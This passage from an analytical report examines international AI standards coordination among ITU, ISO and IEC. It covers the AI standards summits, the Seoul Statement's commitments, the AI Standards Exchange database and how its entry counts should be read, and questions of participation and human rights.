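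If ITU, ISO and IEC had agreed in 2020 on a single way to test language models, they would probably have chosen one that didn't suit the agents of 2026. Several committees trying different tests would waste some effort, but one of them might find a method that works. At the 2023 session, John Omo, head of the African Telecommunications Union, raised a related worry that standards could make practices uniform on the assumption that what is good for Europe is good for the world.

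This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Jamoussi's model. A catalogue can list competing tests, and a coordination group that can only make recommendations has little central control. Gill wasn't against coordination, since he had asked the standards bodies to work "more tightly, more cohesively" a few minutes earlier. His warning applies more to Mujica's ultimate goal of a single shared text. That goal suited video once engineers knew what they wanted to compress and how to compare the results. For AI agents, it would be safer to share definitions and test results first.

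### A possible alliance outside Geneva

ETSI, which develops telecoms standards in Europe, signed a letter of intent in Seoul with South Korea's TTA and Japan's TTC to study the industry-led alliance, under the name "AI Partnership Project". The alliance would be modelled on 3GPP, a partnership of regional and national bodies. According to TeleSemana's *ETSI, TTA y TTC firman una carta de intención* (2026), the three have not yet created an organisation, chosen technologies to work on or set a date for deciding. Bettina Funk, who chairs ETSI's general assembly, said that regions don't always have the same priorities for AI standards and that the cooperation could complement existing work.

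The development of 5G supports her second point. ITU set the performance requirements, 3GPP wrote the detailed specifications, and ITU then recognised them as meeting the requirements. A similar division of work for AI would fit Jamoussi's advice to build on what exists. It would also leave most of the technical decisions with the companies in the partnership, and ITU's member states would have little to do except approve the result.

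ITU has made an exploratory agreement too, signing a letter of intent on AI for telecoms that November with the GSMA, the association of mobile operators. De Looper (2026) reported in *GSMA and ITU sign letter of intent on telecom AI* that the letter is non-binding and came with no funding or timeline. Neither letter shows much yet except that the organisations want to keep their options open.

### The objection from Washington

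The United States has a more political complaint. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration listed ITU among the international bodies that had proposed AI frameworks or strategies. It said too many of these efforts promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or were influenced by Chinese companies that wanted to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. That September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

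Under the administration's plan, officials are to use the American position in standards bodies to promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence, which requires the United States to keep participating in those bodies. An American heads ITU, and Jamoussi's slides list the United States among the countries with a national pavilion at the 2026 AI for Good summit.

A defender of ITU can also reply that its standards are voluntary and that companies from many countries help write them. That reply is reasonable for standards on video compression or energy use, but it is harder to defend for the work Jamoussi describes as putting AI governance into practice, because a government that rejects global governance of AI may accept that description and object to the work. He would meet less resistance in Washington if he presented standards as a way to make products work together, but he would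 have to give up part of his case for why they matter.

### Who gets to take part

Jamoussi admits that participation is unequal. In the 2024 interview he said he wanted more experts from developing countries, more companies (especially small ones from those countries) and more women to take part. Women made up 30 percent of the participants at that year's standards assembly, and he wanted at least 35 percent, with more women chairing study groups. He pointed to ITU's programme for "bridging the standardization gap", which helps experts from developing countries take an active part. He gave no target for developing countries or small firms, so progress on those aims is harder to check.

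ISO's figures show why membership is a poor guide to participation. Alcorta said in 2023 that 80 percent of ISO's members were developing countries. Two years later, Cho said that developing countries made up more than a third of the 60 or so participants in SC 42. That is a considerable presence, but well below their share of ISO as a whole. Even the SC 42 figure counts only listed countries, so it doesn't measure how many people from them draft text or attend every meeting.

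The 2023 session, which Jamoussi moderated at a UN forum in Geneva, dealt with access for human rights groups. Peggy Hicks of the UN human rights office (OHCHR) called for more civil society voices, particularly from the Global South, and for standards bodies to publish their drafts, minutes and decisions free of charge. Vidushi Marda of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 listed five conditions for a process that respects human rights:

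- People can get in, with help for costs and languages where they need it.
- Those in the room have a real say.
- Outsiders can follow the work while it is going on and comment on it.
- The committee explains what it did with each contribution.
- The organisation has a high-level policy commitment to human rights.

An audience member whom Jamoussi addressed as David said he had heard that Nokia belonged to more than 300 standards bodies. He said no charity could keep up with that many.

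Jamoussi replied that access to ITU's process was "wide open". He said that non-governmental organisations can join too, that a chair can invite outside experts and that anyone may take part in a focus group. ITU also gives away its finished standards, whereas ISO and IEC sell most of theirs. He said ITU already had a basis for human rights policy because every UN organisation takes the Human Rights Council's resolution into account.

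His description is most accurate for focus groups. In the study groups, which write the standards, members other than states have "limited rights", according to OHCHR's *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* (2023). Free standards are useful to a small company in Tunis or Dhaka, but Hicks wanted people to see the drafts while they could still change them. Marda had asked for ITU to make its own commitment, which would be stronger than a resolution it takes into account.

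Speakers at the session described some practical steps. The leaders of ITU, ISO and IEC had agreed to raise human rights with the people who chair their technical committees, and the three bodies made a joint commitment on the subject in Seoul in 2025. Gilles Thonet of IEC described evaluation groups that anyone may join before formal standards work begins. One on AI ethics had attracted journalists, sociologists and people interested in religion. Groups like this are an easy way to hear from people who will never join a standards body, though engineers still write the standard afterwards.

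## What have the AI standards summits and the shared database delivered?

Cooperation between ITU, ISO and IEC has led to two summits, a one-page statement of commitments and an online catalogue of AI standards. The catalogue is the most useful of these because anyone can search it. However, ITU reports only the number of entries in the catalogue, not how many people use them.

### Which summit came first?

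The first International AI Standards Summit took place in New Delhi in October 2024, alongside ITU's standardization assembly. But some accounts call the Seoul summit of December 2025 the first, including a headline from techUK (2025), a British technology trade association, and Tech.eu's *The Seoul Statement paves the way for European AI standards*, which calls it "inaugural".

The confusion over which summit came first began on 14 October 2024, when ITU, ISO and IEC announced in New Delhi that they would launch a summit in Seoul the following year. Their press release, reprinted as The Auditor's *2025 International AI Standards Summit* (2024), described that week's meeting in New Delhi as the "first iteration". New Delhi was therefore the first of the series, although ITU ran it with ISO and IEC as partners and attached it to a larger ITU meeting. Seoul was the first to be held as a separate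 event, and all three organisations ran it together.

Between the two, on 11 July 2025, ITU held a day on standards at AI for Good, again with ISO and IEC. ITU called it the "International AI Standards Exchange", so it is easy to confuse with the database that Jamoussi launched there that morning. ITU does not count the day as one of the summits.

South Korea's standards agency hosted the Seoul summit on 2 and 3 December 2025. Published attendance figures differ. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025), a joint press release timed for 9 a.m. on the first day, predicted more than 300 participants from 65 countries. ITU's *Key international organizations align on AI standards*, published the same day, reported those figures as actual attendance. ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026), published in January, put attendance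 at about 270 people from 49 countries. The January figure is probably more accurate because ITU could count the actual attendees by then.

In July 2026 the standards programme was again part of AI for Good, as the *International AI Standards Track during the AI for Good Global Summit 2026* (ITU, 2026). It is unclear whether a third standards summit will follow. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), written for its governing council in March 2026, described the summits as annual. But on 27 November 2026, ITU's standardization home page listed meetings in Paris, Hyderabad and Manchester, and no AI standards summit.

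### The Seoul Statement

In the statement, ITU, ISO and IEC commit themselves to four things:

- They will "actively incorporate socio-technical dimensions" in standards. A program that sorts hospital patients by urgency may be accurate in tests and still do harm if tired nurses accept everything it suggests, so a standard should cover how staff use it as well as how it performs.
- They will deepen their understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other.
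- They will strengthen an inclusive community of different groups to develop and apply AI standards.
- They will work with companies and governments on training and other help for countries that lack expertise.

The statement contains no deadline, budget or target, and names nobody as responsible for its commitments. The commitment on human rights is particularly easy to keep, since an organisation can deepen its understanding without changing any standards. In a stronger explanatory sentence below that commitment, the three organisations say that standards should take account of human rights throughout an AI system's life.

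The three organisations issued the statement on the first morning of the summit, so they must have settled the text beforehand. Any objection raised on the second day came too late to change it. ITU nevertheless told its council that the summit had "adopted" the statement.

The most detailed reaction came from the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics that works on free expression and privacy. It sent speakers to Seoul, and its *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* (2025) called the statement "an important first step" that should be followed by concrete standards. It also complained that some AI standards refer to "applicable legal requirements" instead of international human rights norms. For example, police forces in two countries might buy face-recognition systems that meet the same standard. If only one country's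 law limits how long police may keep the images, both forces would comply, but people in the other country would get much less protection.

techUK hoped for something different. It argued that convergence on international standards would reduce fragmentation and lower the cost of compliance for British companies that sell abroad. This is a reasonable hope, but it conflicts with the Global Network Initiative's. A standard that leaves human rights to local law is easier for every country to accept, which is partly why committees write standards that way. The Seoul Statement endorses both human rights and interoperability across borders, and gives no guidance on what a committee should do when it has to choose.

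Tech.eu, a news site about European technology, approved of the emphasis on how AI affects people in practice. It concluded that alignment on paper is easy, and noted that large European companies are well represented in standards bodies but start-ups often are not.

ITU, ISO and IEC have done some joint work since. By November 2026 they had published a paper on what the international standards system offers for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Follow-up to the statement itself is harder to find. In the March report to its council, ITU gave the statement one sentence and listed no action taken because of it. In his account of the July 2026 summit, which ITU published, Onoe discussed standards at length but did not mention the statement. An outsider cannot tell from either document whether any of the four commitments has changed a draft.

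### The database that Jamoussi launched

The database has a better record than the summits. ITU, ISO and IEC proposed it in New Delhi in October 2024, aiming for 2025, and it was online by July 2025. ITU traces the idea to the Global Digital Compact, but the paragraphs it cites do not mention a standards exchange. A UN advisory body had recommended one in its September 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The body wanted the exchange to include debate about standards and work to identify gaps, as well as a register, but the database is mainly a register.

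Jamoussi presented the shared database on 11 July 2025 as a "one-stop gateway" to AI standards and reports. The first entries came from ITU, ISO, IEC, the IEEE and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical specifications for the internet. Britain's AI Standards Hub joined as a partner. ETSI was contributing by the time ITU published *AI for Good* (2026), a briefing for member states, and South Korea's TTA had joined by July 2026.

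Each entry gives a document's title, publisher, committee, date, status and a short abstract. ITU classifies the document by industry, application and "human-AI activity", meaning the human task that the AI automates. Some entries also describe a use case or link to open-source code. Users can search by keyword and filter the results.

The details about committees and drafts help people who write standards. An engineer who wants to propose a standard for testing medical chatbots can check whether another committee has already started one, and contact that committee before spending two years on a competing standard. This is the most direct way the database could reduce duplication.

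The database was less complete than Onoe suggested when he told the launch panel that it shows a "full picture" of standards in all areas. A year later, the contributors he listed still did not include CEN and CENELEC, the European organisations writing standards to support the EU's AI Act, or C2PA, whose specification underlies Content Credentials.

Somebody also has to keep the database's entries up to date, or it will fill with abandoned drafts and withdrawn standards. Jamoussi said that a steering committee of all the contributing bodies would keep up the momentum. ITU calls it a coordination committee and gives it responsibility for governance, updates and the information each entry must contain. The committee was still a plan at the launch, and in January 2026 ITU submitted a paper on the database's governance to the advisory group that oversees its standards work.

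### A search for health standards

To show the audience how the database worked, Jamoussi had a colleague search for AI in health. They filtered for international standards and human-AI activity, then selected the IEEE, and three standards appeared. "You can click on the standard and have access to it", Jamoussi said, according to Digital Watch.

Three is a small number for an organisation that had just contributed more than 100 AI standards, according to IEEE SA's *IEEE Standards Commitment to Advancing AI Governance Includes Impactful Contributions* (2025). The count may be right, since most AI standards are not about health, but a search by industry can also miss useful documents. For example, a general standard on bias could matter a great deal to a hospital, but this search would not find it unless someone had also classified it under health.

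Suppose a health ministry wants to buy a program that reads chest X-rays. A search of the shared database gives its staff a list of documents they might not have known about, which could save them several days of work. The list does not show which standard is best, whether any laboratory can test a product against a given standard, or whether another ministry has relied on it.

They may not be able to read the standards either. ITU links each database entry to the publisher's own page rather than storing the text, and some publishers charge for access. ITU, the IETF and ETSI provide their finished standards free. ISO, IEC and the IEEE sell most of theirs, though the IEEE offers a set on AI ethics and governance free.

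The IETF publishes its working drafts, but ISO, IEC and ITU mostly restrict theirs to people who take part in the work. An outsider who looks up a restricted draft in the database may therefore find little more than a title and a summary. Jamoussi's word "access" is accurate for ITU standards in force but misleading for many other entries.

### What the totals count

ITU publishes two easily confused sets of figures: the number of entries in the shared database from all contributors, and the number of AI documents that ITU itself has published or is working on.

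| Date | Entries in the shared database | ITU's own AI documents |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Not yet launched | Over 100 published, about 120 in preparation |
| July 2025 | Over 700 | |
| November 2025 | Over 700 | Over 400 in one presentation, over 470 in a paper 11 days later |
| March 2026 | Over 800 | Over 470 |
| June 2026 | Over 870 on the website, over 900 in Jamoussi's slides | Over 470 |

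The database grew by about 200 entries in its first year. Part of that growth probably came from new contributors such as ETSI, whose existing documents could be added without anybody writing a new standard. The two figures for June 2026 differ slightly, which may only mean that the text of ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database* was out of date when Jamoussi (2026) gave the higher figure in *ITU & the AI for Good Summit journey*.

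ITU's total seems to have doubled in 18 months, though some of the later counts include other publications. ITU (2025) reported over 400 "AI standards & technical reports" on 6 November 2025, and 11 days later ITU told a UN commission that it had over 470 "AI standards". None of the later documents includes the number of finished standards among the 470, so the total can't be properly compared with the 2024 figure of about 100 published standards.

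ITU credits its multimedia committee, which works on subjects such as video, images and sound, with more than 150 AI-related Recommendations. If ITU's total of AI documents includes those 150, about a third come from this one committee. The committee worked with ISO and IEC to develop JPEG AI, an image format that uses machine learning to make files smaller.

Neither total measures how much the standards are used. A video format in millions of phones, a draft that a committee later abandons, and a technical report that describes a field but sets no requirements each count as one document. The totals do show that many people are working on AI standards, and the database figure shows how much of that work one search can find. To learn whether the standards affect AI products, ITU would need other numbers, such as how many regulators refer to them or how many products have passed a test based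 on them.

### Has the promised training begun?

At the launch, Jamoussi said that "standards-based capacity building" would come to the database in 2026. These courses teach people to apply particular standards or take part in writing them. ITU's 2026 briefing for member states still marked the training as "coming in 2026". In June the database's website listed capacity building as one of three components and advertised future courses from various providers, but named no course or starting date. Onoe did not mention the training in his July account. This suggests it had not started by the summer of 2026.

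ITU runs other courses on AI standards. In 2025 it used money from Japan to hold workshops in India, Malaysia, Bhutan and Cambodia, which trained 253 people from 16 countries. Onoe also announced an AI for Good Lab in July 2026 to help developing countries with skills and standards. These may well be more useful to an official in Bhutan than a list of links, but ITU does not present them as the training that Jamoussi promised for the database.

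### A first step, and the evidence from Britain

On Jamoussi's panel, Philippe Metzger of IEC called the database "a very valuable step", then added "but it's just that". He said that people would judge standards bodies by "real outcomes" and by the effect their standards had. Digital Watch's transcript mistakenly attributes these remarks to Paul Gaskell, a British government official. The context shows that Metzger was speaking, because Jamoussi had just called on Philippe, the speaker mentioned sitting next to Paul, and Jamoussi thanked Philippe afterwards.

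Metzger's warning carries extra weight because IEC is one of the organisations behind the database and had reason to praise it. He suggested looking for results at Britain's AI Standards Hub, which he wanted other countries to take inspiration from. The government-funded hub brings together the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory.

An introductory post by the AI Standards Hub said its catalogue contained nearly 300 standards, published or in development, from 15 organisations. The catalogue also includes standards that are relevant to AI but not specific to it, such as those on data and IT governance. ITU's database started with more than twice as many entries from a third as many organisations, which is another reason not to judge a catalogue by its size.

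The Hub also holds its own global summits. Gaskell said people from more than 40 countries attended the first, in London in March 2025. The second, in Glasgow a year later, covered standards, measurement and assurance in practice (AI Standards Hub, 2026).

Gaskell offered the panel's only evidence that a shared catalogue helps. He said that users of the Hub's catalogue had found it effective, and that it increased awareness and understanding of AI standards. This is encouraging, but he gave no figures and did not say how many users had replied or what the Hub had asked them. People who send feedback about a standards catalogue are also likely to care about standards already. Even if his account is right, it shows only that users learned about standards. It does not show that a company changed a product or a regulator wrote a better rule as a result.
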